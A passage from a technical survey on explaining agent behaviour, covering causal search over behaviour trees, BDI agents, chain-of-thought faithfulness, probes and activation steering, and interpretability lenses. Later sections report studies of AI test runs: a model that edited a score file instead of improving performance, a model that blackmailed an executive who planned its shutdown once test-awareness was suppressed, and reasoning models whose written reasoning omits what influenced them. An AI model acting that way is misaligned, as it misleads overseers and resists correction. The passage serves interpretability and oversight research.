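To test the search, Love and colleagues ran a robot twice, changing one fact before the second run. If the robot's behaviour differed, they asked about the first difference and checked whether the explanations included the changed fact. With randomly generated trees, behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons, and the search found the changed fact in all 687. In the memory exercise, behaviour differed in 196 comparisons, and the search found the changed fact in all of those too.

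This perfect score is unsurprising, because the search tries every single change, including the one that turns the second run back into the first, and should always find that change if the model is correct. In the memory exercise, the researchers also based the model on the rules of their own simulation. The tests are good evidence that the program works as designed, but they don't show how well it would work with a model based on a designer's imperfect knowledge of a real building.

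The researchers gave the same task to two language models, phi4 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Both received the tree, the designer's knowledge, the log and examples of correct answers. One prompt asked for a single reason and the other for several, each with its counterfactual.

| Method | Found the changed fact | Mean time | Runs that cited a non-existent variable |
|---|---|---|---|
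| Causal search | 100% | 0.5 s | None |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 2.3 s | 188 of 190 |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 4.3 s | 161 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 14.3 s | 8 of 195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 23.8 s | 31 of 179 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the language models. A model limited to one reason can choose a valid one and still miss the changed fact, while the search returns all the reasons it finds. When DeepSeek-R1 gave one reason, it was among the search's valid reasons 59 per cent of the time, compared with the 45 per cent in the table. Some of the non-existent variables were also just misnamed, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement". Even so, explanations that are wrong about four times in ten are not much use to someone investigating a robot's mistake.

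Both models were small enough to run on the researchers' own computer, and current models would probably do much better. Love and colleagues concede that splitting the task among several language-model calls might also help, though they expect hallucinations to persist. A language model could instead translate the user's question into a formal query and leave the reasoning to the search. This seems more sensible, since the search is already fast and its answers can be checked against the model.

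### Belief–desire–intention agents

A behaviour tree records what the robot does under which conditions, but the robot's goals are only implicit in the names of the tree's nodes. Belief–desire–intention (BDI) agents store their goals explicitly. The design comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of people as planners. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes beliefs as what the agent knows about the world, desires as what it wants, and intentions as what it actually pursues.

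Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues explain in *Why Bad Coffee?* how to construct such an agent's answer to a "why" question. They add *valuings* to beliefs and desires as a third kind of reason. Valuings are preferences, such as liking good coffee more than bad. The idea comes from Bertram Malle's research on how people explain their own actions.

Take the coffee robot from the beginning, and suppose it goes to the shop while Ann is out and the kitchen machine is available. To explain this, the algorithm collects three kinds of reason from the goal tree and the log:

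- It adds the goals above the action in the tree, here getting shop coffee. It omits the general goal of getting coffee, because the specific goal already implies it.
- It adds the beliefs that made the chosen plan possible and those that ruled out other plans. The robot had money, and Ann was not in her office.
- For each plan that was possible but not chosen, it adds a preference. The robot preferred shop coffee to kitchen coffee.

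The answer can also include preparatory steps and failed attempts. For example, it can say that the robot paid because it had to pay before it could get the coffee. If the robot had first gone to Ann's office and found that she had just left, the answer would mention that too. So that the program can explain the preferences themselves, the designer labels each plan with the coffee's quality, its price and the distance, and ranks these by importance. The program can then add that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most, or that the robot accepted worse coffee because it was cheaper and closer.

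Survey participants liked explanations that included the agent's preferences. In the first of two surveys, 109 people ranked five explanations of the coffee robot's behaviour. They favoured the one that combined beliefs with preferences and the one that compared the options concretely. In the second survey, about a software assistant, preferences were again the component most strongly linked to a high ranking. Participants did not favour explanations that included preparatory steps. Winikoff and Sidorenko, in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, also found evidence that explanations with a single factor are too short.

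Longer explanations are not always better, though. In Winikoff's later survey, people who received contrastive answers trusted the agent more than those who received full ones. The median ratings were 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for a pancake robot, and 3.67 versus 3.17 for a search-and-rescue drone. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He describes the agents as trustworthy, so the survey can't show whether explanations would help people notice a bad decision.

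### Tracing a belief to an event

The agents in Davies and Esfandiari's *Ex-Plan* use AgentSpeak, a programming language in which each plan has a trigger, a list of conditions and a body of steps. In one example, a household robot orders beer online when its owner expected it to take one from the fridge. The explanation "Because I believed there was no beer in the fridge" doesn't tell the owner where that belief came from, so Davies and Esfandiari look for its source in the log.

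The program finds the plan that produced the order and the most similar plan that contains the expected action. It then lists the conditions that only the second plan requires. Here the only one is that the fridge contains beer. The program searches backwards through the log for the last event that made this condition false. It finds that when the robot got to the fridge, it removed its belief that beer was available.

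The answer's usefulness depends on where the search stops. In another example, a self-driving car turns left when its passenger expected a right turn. The two plans differ in the direction stored as the car's route choice, so the program returns the moment when the car deleted "right". This answer is accurate but explains little, because the traffic report that caused the deletion comes earlier in the log. The method can extend its answer to earlier events if the log records which plan made each change. Davies and Esfandiari tested the method on three small programs of this kind, without users.

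### Different levels for developers and users

A developer looking for a bug may need the name of the plan, while a recipient wants to know what happened to a parcel. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of explanation, all based on the same log. The table gives examples of these levels for a BDI version of the delivery robot.

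| Level | Intended for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Developers | The agent selected plan 7 for the goal "return parcel" and started the action "go to depot" |
| Design | Designers of the agent | The agent went to the depot because it had formed the intention to return the parcel |
| Domain | Users and domain experts | The robot brought the parcel back because the recipient's office was locked |

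Mapping functions combine low-level events into higher-level ones, and each level has its own rule for finding causes. At the implementation level, the program links an event to the closest goal within the same intention. At the design level, it links an action to the intention behind it, and the intention to a goal. The user can read the whole sequence as a story and ask about any event in it.

Yan and colleagues have built a prototype for the first two levels. They leave the domain level, the one most users would need, for future work because it requires a description of the system's requirements that the log does not contain. The framework also explains only one agent at a time, so it leaves out much of what happens when several robots share a building.

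### Are these explanations faithful by construction?

Explanations of this kind describe the program that chose the action, so they are largely faithful to the control structure, though not automatically faithful in other respects. If the log is accurate, the failure of "get through the door" is why the delivery robot did not drive to the desk, because no other process could have made that decision.

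Even at this level, the explanation depends on details that the log may omit. Davies and Esfandiari point out that some agents derive beliefs from rules without recording the change, so a search of the log could miss the change that mattered. The log may also lack the reason for choosing between two possible plans. Winikoff's basic algorithm infers a preference from the choice itself, reporting that the agent preferred the plan it chose to the others available. If the program simply takes the first suitable plan in its file, the coffee robot could report a preference for shop coffee without ever having compared the options. Winikoff provides a separate type of node for choices made in a fixed order, where the algorithm reports no preferences, but the designer has to label these choices correctly.

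The claim fails inside a learned component. Suppose the delivery robot's door check is a neural network that classifies camera images. "The door check failed" is still a faithful reason for pressing the opener, but it doesn't explain why the network classified the image as a closed door, which might have been due to a shadow. A causal model can hide this problem. If the designer lists "the door is open" as the check's input, the search's result will be that an open door would have led to a delivery. But the network's actual input is pixels, and it might have misclassified the open door as well. Testing this would require an image of the same corridor with the door open. The same limit applies to a language model component, even one that writes out its reasoning, because the text is not a record of the network's computation.

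Randomness causes a related problem, which Love and colleagues consider probably the biggest limitation of their method. The search assumes that a node always returns the same result for the same facts. If the opener works only some of the time, the program might change an irrelevant fact, rerun the node, get a success by luck and report that fact as the reason.

With faulty perception, however, an explanation can be faithful to the robot's reasoning but false about the world. Suppose the door was open, but sunlight made the sensor report that it was closed. "I went back because the door was closed" correctly identifies the belief that made the robot turn round, but the recipient will conclude that somebody had shut the door. The counterfactual that the robot would have delivered if the door had been open is also wrong, since the door was open and the robot did not deliver. "I went back because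 my sensor showed a closed door" would be accurate, but the causal model can only produce this explanation if it has separate variables for the door and the sensor reading. A log of when the belief arose also helps, because someone can compare that moment with the camera footage.

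## Reasoning steps and internal features of neural agents

A language model's written reasoning can influence its action, even though it is not a record of the network's computation. The network writes one piece of text at a time and takes everything it has already written as input, so an early sentence can change a later decision, but researchers have to test whether it does. They can apply similar tests to components of the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes between input and output.

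### When a written step is part of the decision

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a language model writes, "The battery is at 18 per cent. I should recharge. Drive to the dock," and then docks. "I should recharge" is a component of this decision only if changing it changes the action. Replacing it with "I should finish the hall", for example, should make the cleaner carry on cleaning. The camera image must also not determine the action independently of the text. Otherwise the cleaner could be docking because daylight is fading, whatever it writes about its battery.

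Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn these conditions into a definition. A vision-language-action model is a network that receives images and text and outputs movements, usually for a robot. Theirs plans a car's path and writes three steps first:

camera images and the car's motion (o) → description of the scene (z₁) → justification (z₂) → manoeuvre (z₃) → path (a)

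In general, each step in such a model can draw on everything before it, including the images:

π(a, z | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | z₁, o) · π(z₃ | z₁, z₂, o) · π(a | z, o)

In the researchers' ideal of a faithful model, each step depends only on the one before it:

π(a, z | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

Here the images appear only in the first factor, so they can affect the path only through the text. The model is *mechanistically faithful* if overwriting a step has the effect that this chain predicts:

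p(a | do(z_k = z_k′), o, earlier steps) = E[ p(a | z₃) ], averaged over the later steps that z_k′ leads to

As in the causal search for behaviour trees, "do" marks a forced value. If someone changes the manoeuvre from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the path has to bend right, even if the images would normally make the car go straight.

Taken literally, this definition is too strict. The words "lane keeping" do not describe the curve of the road, so a planner given only those words could not stay in its lane. A more realistic definition would require the text to determine the manoeuvre and the images to supply only the geometry.

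### Training for consistent steps

Foutter and colleagues consider the definition impractical to optimise directly, because checking it means overwriting steps and observing the results. They instead reward the planner for steps that fit together. They check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, the manoeuvre fits the justification, and the path fits both the manoeuvre and the justification. Comparing the path directly with the justification is meant to catch a car that carries out the stated manoeuvre in a way that contradicts its stated reason.

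A second model, called Pinocchio, judges the pairs. The researchers trained it on labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy in predicting Gemini's labels was 87 per cent. Training then maximises

E[ −ADE + Σ λ log c(u, v) ], summed over the five pairs (u, v)

ADE, the average displacement error, is the mean distance between the planned positions and those of the human driver. The term c(u, v) is the critic's estimated probability that v is consistent with u, and λ is the weight of that pair. When this probability is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0 and barely changes the reward. A probability of 0.1 has a logarithm of −2.3, which lowers the reward.

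The researchers trained the planner on about 100,000 driving scenarios from the United States and tested it on about 20,000 from Germany. The table compares it with three other versions.

| Training | Path error | All five pairs consistent | Description fits scene | Path fits manoeuvre | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, imitation only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
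| Reward for accurate paths | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Reward for agreeing with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Reward for accurate paths and consistency | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

The consistency reward raised full consistency by 18 percentage points compared with training for path accuracy alone, but it also increased path error by about 4 per cent. Nearly 40 per cent of outputs still contained an inconsistency. Gemini also evaluated the final results, so part of the gain may come from the planner learning to match Gemini's judgements, including its mistakes.

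### Does consistency establish influence?

Consistent steps do not show that the text influenced the path. As Foutter and colleagues acknowledge, a planner can write a perfectly consistent account while computing its path without using the text. Training cannot rule this out, because a planner can earn the consistency reward either by making its path depend more on the text or by getting better at writing text that fits the path it would have taken anyway.

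The researchers call consistency a necessary condition for mechanistic faithfulness, but they assume in their proof that the text affects the action according to its ordinary meaning. A planner that always turned left after writing "turn right" would be inconsistent, but its text would still determine its path.

Other experiments in the paper give some evidence that images influence the driving path without going through the written reasoning. The paper examines 200 outputs from Alpamayo, an existing family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning. The training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

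They also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 images of German roads and asked Gemini whether each planner had responded. The planner with the consistency reward changed its path appropriately in 31.8 per cent of scenes and its reasoning in 18.2 per cent. It did both and correctly attributed the manoeuvre to the hazard in only 7.6 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.6 per cent for Alpamayo. The reported 1.6-fold improvement is therefore about five scenes instead of three.

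The gap between the planner's own percentages is more informative. The path was appropriate in 21 scenes and the reasoning in 12, so in at least nine scenes the path was appropriate but the reasoning was not. If Gemini judged these scenes correctly, information about the hazard probably affected the path without passing through the reasoning text. A more direct test would replace "continue" with "brake" in the finished planner's reasoning and count how often the car brakes. The main results do not include such a count.

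### What written reasoning leaves out

Written steps can influence a decision and still omit something that influenced it more. Researchers often test for omissions by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint probably influenced its answer, so the researchers check whether the written steps mention the hint.

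*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 openly available reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

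These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the fair objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider option B more carefully, after which the written argument for B determines the answer. That argument would be faithful but incomplete, because it would not tell a user why the model considered B. Keyword checks can also err in the other direction, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning.

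A more capable model's written reasoning is not necessarily more informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Reading a plan from activations

Because an agent's written reasoning may omit the cause of its behaviour, researchers can look for the cause inside the network, which also works for agents that write nothing. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban had learned to plan, even though it was not given a planning module. In this puzzle, the player must push four boxes onto four targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

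The agent's network has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers represent two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each concept takes the value up, down, left, right or never. The correct value depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers took it from recordings of 3,000 games.

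To find out whether the network represents a concept, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the concept from the activations. For each value k it computes a score:

score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 activations for one square and w_k is a list of 32 learned weights. The probe's answer is the value with the highest score. Five values require only 160 weights, and this simplicity matters because a powerful classifier might work out the agent's next moves itself. The researchers also trained similar probes on the board alone, without the network's activations. These did far worse, so the information probably came from the agent's own computation.

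When the researchers applied the probes to every square, the results usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes appeared to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, the routes predicted its later behaviour better with each additional round of computation. An explanation based on an early reading could therefore describe a plan that the agent later abandons.

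### Changing the plan

A successful probe shows that information is present in the network, but the agent may not use it. To test this, Bush and colleagues changed the activations and watched what the agent did:

g′ = g + w_k

This pushes the network towards representing value k for that square. The experiment used levels built with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. The intervention added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. It succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The baseline added random vectors of similar size.

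| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently uses these representations to choose its route. The random vectors also worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any disturbance near the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success rates varied greatly between sets, and the researchers tried only five sets. The evidence is therefore strongest for the agent's own route and weakest for the box's route in layer 1.

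Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined another Sokoban agent of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its *channels*, each of which holds one number per square, and found that many directly represent a direction of movement. They found no pattern in 21 channels.

To check their labels, they erased what the 59 channels associated with routes had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. They also tried to make the agent choose a different action by changing the channels' activations during 10,000 moves. This worked 86.3 per cent of the time with channels for box movements, but only 53.2 per cent of the time with channels for the agent's own movements.

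The channels labelled as representing the agent's movements did predict where it would go, so the lower figure does not mean that the labels were wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels affect the agent's choice only when it is not pushing a box, and the test included moves of both kinds. This may also explain why probes for the agent's movements succeeded only 20.7 per cent of the time here, although similar vectors had worked in over 90 per cent of Bush's levels, where the agent was walking to the boxes. The two studies also measured success differently, so the figures are not directly comparable.

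The researchers also traced how the network's weights build a plan. Some weights extend a route one square at a time, and negative values at obstacles make the route shrink back so that another can replace it. From this, they predicted that strengthening the weights would stabilise longer routes. After they multiplied the weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

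### Labelling features automatically

People can inspect 96 channels by hand, but a large language model may have millions of internal features. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. These features are usually easier to interpret than single activations, but they come without labels.

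To name one, a program collects passages in which the feature is strongly active and asks a language model what they have in common. The answer might be "running out of power". The scoring model then receives this label and has to predict the feature's activity in other passages. Four scores are in use:

| Score | Task for the scoring model | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's activation at each word | Predicted and actual activations rise and fall together |
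| Detection | Decide whether a passage activates the feature | The model separates active passages from random ones |
| Fuzzing | Decide whether the marked words in a passage activate the feature | The model identifies the right words |
| Purity | Rate how well passages match the label | The strongest activations occur in matching passages |

In simulation, for example, a feature's activations on the four words of "The battery is flat" might be 0, 9, 1 and 5. If the scoring model predicts 0, 8, 0 and 6, the correlation is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

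*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

Later work casts doubt on how much a score reveals about an individual feature. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features per experiment in two language models, then repeated the process with one detail changed. They measured reliability as the share of variation that comes from stable differences between features:

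reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

When only the wording of the labels changed, simulation had good reliability (0.86 and 0.93 in the two models), but fuzzing had just 0.24 and 0.27. With a different random sample of example passages, the reliability of simulation fell to about zero. For every score except fuzzing, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The average scores changed much less, so looking only at averages would miss the problem. An explanation of one action depends on particular features, so a good score from a single run is weak evidence that their labels are right.

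All four scores measure only whether a label predicts when a feature is active, so improving them would not show how the feature affects the agent's next action.

### Words the network is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic took the opposite approach in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) and labelled internal patterns by their effect on the output. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the words that the model produces, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

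J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The term h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ for those at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much h_final,t′ changes for a small change in h_ℓ,t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the current activations and converting the result into word scores gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce.

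The list can include words that the model never writes. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the model answers "8". When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". On 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54 per cent of the time in the smallest model tested and 70 per cent in two larger ones.

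These patterns make up a small part of the network's activity. The researchers built a probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part that the lens can express in words and a remainder. The verbal part accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers prevented the verbal part from changing as a result. At least for these questions, the concepts appear to influence the answer mostly through the part that the model can put into words.

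The study also provides evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest verbal patterns at each position, the model's performance on mathematical word problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it answered directly. They interpret this to mean that the written steps store intermediate results that the network would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

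Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. This is useful to an auditor, but the word does not show whether the model intended to manipulate someone or had merely classified the edit as manipulation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the lens lists concepts but cannot show how they relate to one another. It also works mainly with single words, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers.

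In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. The lens found "blackmail" while the model was reading, and it also found "fake" and "fictional". The model never threatened blackmail, but when Anthropic suppressed the patterns associated with being in a test, it sometimes did. The labels alone could not have shown that recognising the test was helping to prevent this behaviour.

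### What a correct label leaves open

A feature can have the right label and be active at the right moment without causing the behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues showed this with eight text passages, one of them in Spanish. The name of the passage's language appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage or find a sentence in another language. The researchers then replaced the "Spanish" pattern with the "French" one. The model now named the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. It would therefore be wrong to cite the "Spanish" pattern as the reason for the Spanish continuation.

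The absence of a label is not conclusive either. When the model continued a text with fixed-width lines, it broke the lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the model had to say how long a line was. In the first task, the network had used information about line length in a form that the lens did not detect.

The same questions would arise for a feature in the vacuum cleaner's network that is active whenever the battery is below 20 per cent. "Battery low" would be a correct label whether the feature makes the cleaner dock or only switches on a warning light. To find out if it affects docking, someone would have to suppress the feature in a state where the cleaner docks and see whether it still does. If the cleaner carries on cleaning, the feature was necessary for docking in that state, though fading daylight may have been necessary too.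 If it still docks, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may have supplied the same information.

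## Turning components into sentences

Once a method has found the components behind an action, a program still has to write about them. Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner stores this record:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent | Cleaner 1 |
| Behaviour | Return to dock |
| Trigger | Battery at 18%, below the limit of 20% |
| Time | 14:32 |

Getting from the record to a sentence takes four steps:

1. Choose the content. An owner who has just asked "Why did you leave the hall?" knows which cleaner it was and when it left, so the answer needs only the behaviour and the trigger. An engineer comparing a week of records from three cleaners needs all four fields.
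2. Put it in order. Starting with the behaviour suits a "why" question, while starting with the trigger suits a report of the day's events.
3. Set the level of detail. "Its battery was low" is easier to read than "its battery was at 18 per cent, below the limit of 20", but it doesn't help the owner predict when the cleaner will next turn back.
4. Produce grammatical text, with the right tense, articles and pronouns.

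### Templates, realisers and language models

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[Agent] returned to the dock at [time] because [trigger]." Filling the gaps from the agent's record gives "Cleaner 1 returned to the dock at 14:32 because its battery was below 20 per cent." Templates fail when a record doesn't fit the expected pattern. If two cleaners dock together, the result might be "Cleaners 1 and 2 returned to the dock because its battery was below 20 per cent." *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) calls the early template-based methods for explaining learned agents brittle.

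A template cannot add a trigger that is missing from the record, but its fixed "because" implies a cause whatever the record contains. If the program fills the trigger field with a condition that merely happened to be true at 14:32, the sentence will present a coincidence as a cause.

A rule-based realiser separates grammar from content. SimpleNLG, a widely used library, takes a specification such as subject "cleaner", verb "return", complement "to the dock" and tense "past", and produces the sentence. Changing one setting gives "did not return", and a plural subject gets a plural verb. The library does not choose or check the facts, so its faulty sentences are usually grammatical but wrong or unclear in content. For example, in "The cleaner returned to the dock because it was at 18 per cent", "it" could mean the cleaner or the dock.

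A language model can carry out all four steps at once and can handle unusual records. It might write, "The cleaner went back to its dock at 14:32 because its battery had dropped to 18 per cent and it could have got stranded." The behaviour, time and battery level come from the record, but the model has inferred the danger of getting stranded from general knowledge. That danger is probably why the programmer set the limit. Language models can also leave out a condition or change its meaning and, unlike with a small set of templates, a developer cannot read every possible sentence in advance.

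Another option is to use the language model only to understand the question. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026), a language model interprets the user's question, and the answer is a list of state conditions relevant to the action. If the model misunderstands the question, the user gets an answer to a different question, which is easier to notice than an invented reason.

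### Learning from human commentary

Upol Ehsan and colleagues trained a network on explanations by people playing *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes how players thought aloud during the game while speech recognition transcribed their comments. The players then stepped through their actions and corrected the text. The researchers treated explanation as translation from a game situation and an action into an English sentence.

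The researchers first tested this with artificial explanations. Rules generated sentences that resembled the players' comments, which let the researchers measure the network's accuracy. They then showed 53 people videos of three agents that explained their actions in different styles.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) collected explanations of more than 2,000 actions from 60 players. Participants in the evaluation then watched the agent, a frog, make a move and rated three explanations of it: one generated by the network, one that three researchers had unanimously chosen as the best, and one picked at random from the players' explanations. The criteria included whether an explanation sounded human, justified the action and helped the participant understand why the agent acted as it did.

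However, human players made the moves in these videos, so the explanations could not report an artificial agent's decision-making. The ratings therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If the network writes "I moved left because a car was coming", a reader can check the car and the move against the game, but the stated reason comes from what players said in similar situations.

### Rewarding text that gives away the decision

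Instead of imitating human comments, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Translate Policy to Language*, reward a language model for explanations from which a reader can work out what the agent did. The model sees the context of a decision, such as the preceding states, actions and rewards in a game. It does not see the decision itself, because it could then simply restate it. Training aims to maximise

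E[ M(a | c, y) ]

where c is the context, y is the explanation, a is the agent's actual decision, and M is the score that a reader of c and y gives to a. The model also gets a reward for each sentence, equal to the change in the score when the reader sees that sentence.

Human readers would be expensive, so three other language models act as readers. Their judgements contain errors, and Yang and colleagues try to reduce these with a rectified flow, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples. Here a sample is a set of scores, one for each possible decision. The flow φ learns by minimising

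E[ ‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, z_t, c, y)‖² ], with z_t = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀

Here z₀ is random noise, z₁ is a set of scores from one of the readers, and t runs from 0 to 1. Training teaches φ the direction from the noise to the scores, using only cases where the reader found the right decision. The reward is the actual decision's score, averaged over several starting points.

In one example, a restaurant customer slips on an egg roll and sues. The explanation includes the fact that the egg roll had been on the floor for a long time, which is the legal ground for the correct answer, B. A reader model still assigned A a probability of 0.93. The flow assigned B a score of 0.93, so the explanation was correctly rewarded.

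Yang and colleagues also prove that the flow's distance from human judgements is at most ε + L√n |σ − σᵣ|, where ε is the flow's fitting error, L limits how much the flow can magnify differences, n is the number of possible decisions, σ is the spread of the starting noise and σᵣ is the spread of the readers' errors. The readers' own distance from human judgements is √n σᵣ, so the flow helps if σ is close to σᵣ. The main proof assumes that the readers' errors are random and follow a bell curve. This may not hold if all three readers make the same mistakes, as models trained on similar text could.

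The researchers evaluated the explanations by asking GPT-4o to infer each decision from its explanation. The table shows how often it succeeded for professional exam questions, mathematical word problems and a combat game based on *StarCraft II*.

| Task | Reward from the flow | Reward directly from the readers | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat game | 76.4% | 64.0% | 72.2% |
| Exam questions | 77.2% | 70.3% | 75.3% |
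| Word problems | 80.4% | 69.4% | 76.3% |

Some explanations stated the decision outright, but hiding these statements from GPT-4o reduced accuracy by only 1.8 to 3.6 percentage points. Forty-five people also tried to infer answers to the word problems, with three samples each. They were right 89.2 per cent of the time with the new method and 63.5 per cent with the better of two alternatives.

The results for exam questions and word problems are weak evidence of how well the method explains an agent. The "decision" in these examples is the correct answer, so a model will do well if it solves the problem and writes down its solution, regardless of how another system reached that answer. The combat game is a better test because the decision is a trained agent's action. But the explaining model still has no access to the agent's network and works like a surrogate that writes sentences. A reader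 can trace a statement about a unit's remaining health to the game record, but the claim that the unit's health led to the action comes from the language model. A false reason earns as much reward as the true one if both point to the same action.

### Choosing a tool for each question

*TalkToAgent* keeps the language model closer to evidence about the agent by having it run explanation tools and describe their output. The researchers tested it on an agent that controls two pumps feeding four connected water tanks. The agent has to keep the two lower tanks at target levels. Five copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, have different roles:

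- The coordinator reads the user's question and selects a tool and its settings, such as the time in question.
- The coder writes any program code the tool needs.
- The evaluator checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- The debugger suggests corrections if it does not.
- The explainer describes the resulting charts in words.

If a user asks which measurements mattered most, the coordinator selects a tool that calculates Shapley values. For a question about what the agent is trying to achieve, it selects reward decomposition. For a "why not" or "what if" question, it runs a simulation with different pump settings, which the user can specify exactly or describe loosely. If the user asks for "more conservative" behaviour, for example, the coordinator chooses a number α below 1, and the program calculates

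new setting = previous new setting + α (agent's setting − previous new setting)

With α = 0.3, the pump moves only 30 per cent of the way to the agent's setting at each step. A user can also ask for an entirely different controller, such as one that switches the pumps between two voltages, and the coder writes it.

The coordinator chose the right type of tool for 97.5 per cent of 90 test questions when its prompt included examples, and for 96.6 per cent without them. The smallest model tested scored 85.0 per cent without examples. Most errors involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled, so some may have been harmless. The researchers generated the questions themselves, but real users might be less clear about what they want.

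For reward decomposition, the coder receives the program code that calculated the agent's reward in training:

r = −[ 100 e₁² + 100 e₂² + ‖Δu‖² ]

Here e₁ and e₂ are the lower tanks' scaled distances from their targets, and Δu is the change in the pump settings. The coder rewrites the function to return three named numbers instead of their sum. A simulation then shows how each number changes over time. The paper reports no accuracy figure for this rewriting. Ordinary code could check that the numbers add up to the original reward at every step, but not whether the names are appropriate.

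The written answers received only a qualitative evaluation, and two of the printed examples show why this is not enough. In one, the explainer was asked what the agent was trying to achieve at a particular moment. It answered that the action was mainly aimed at reducing the second tank's error, citing the large penalty for that tank. The penalty comes from the tool, but it only shows that the tank was far from its target, not that the agent was prioritising it.

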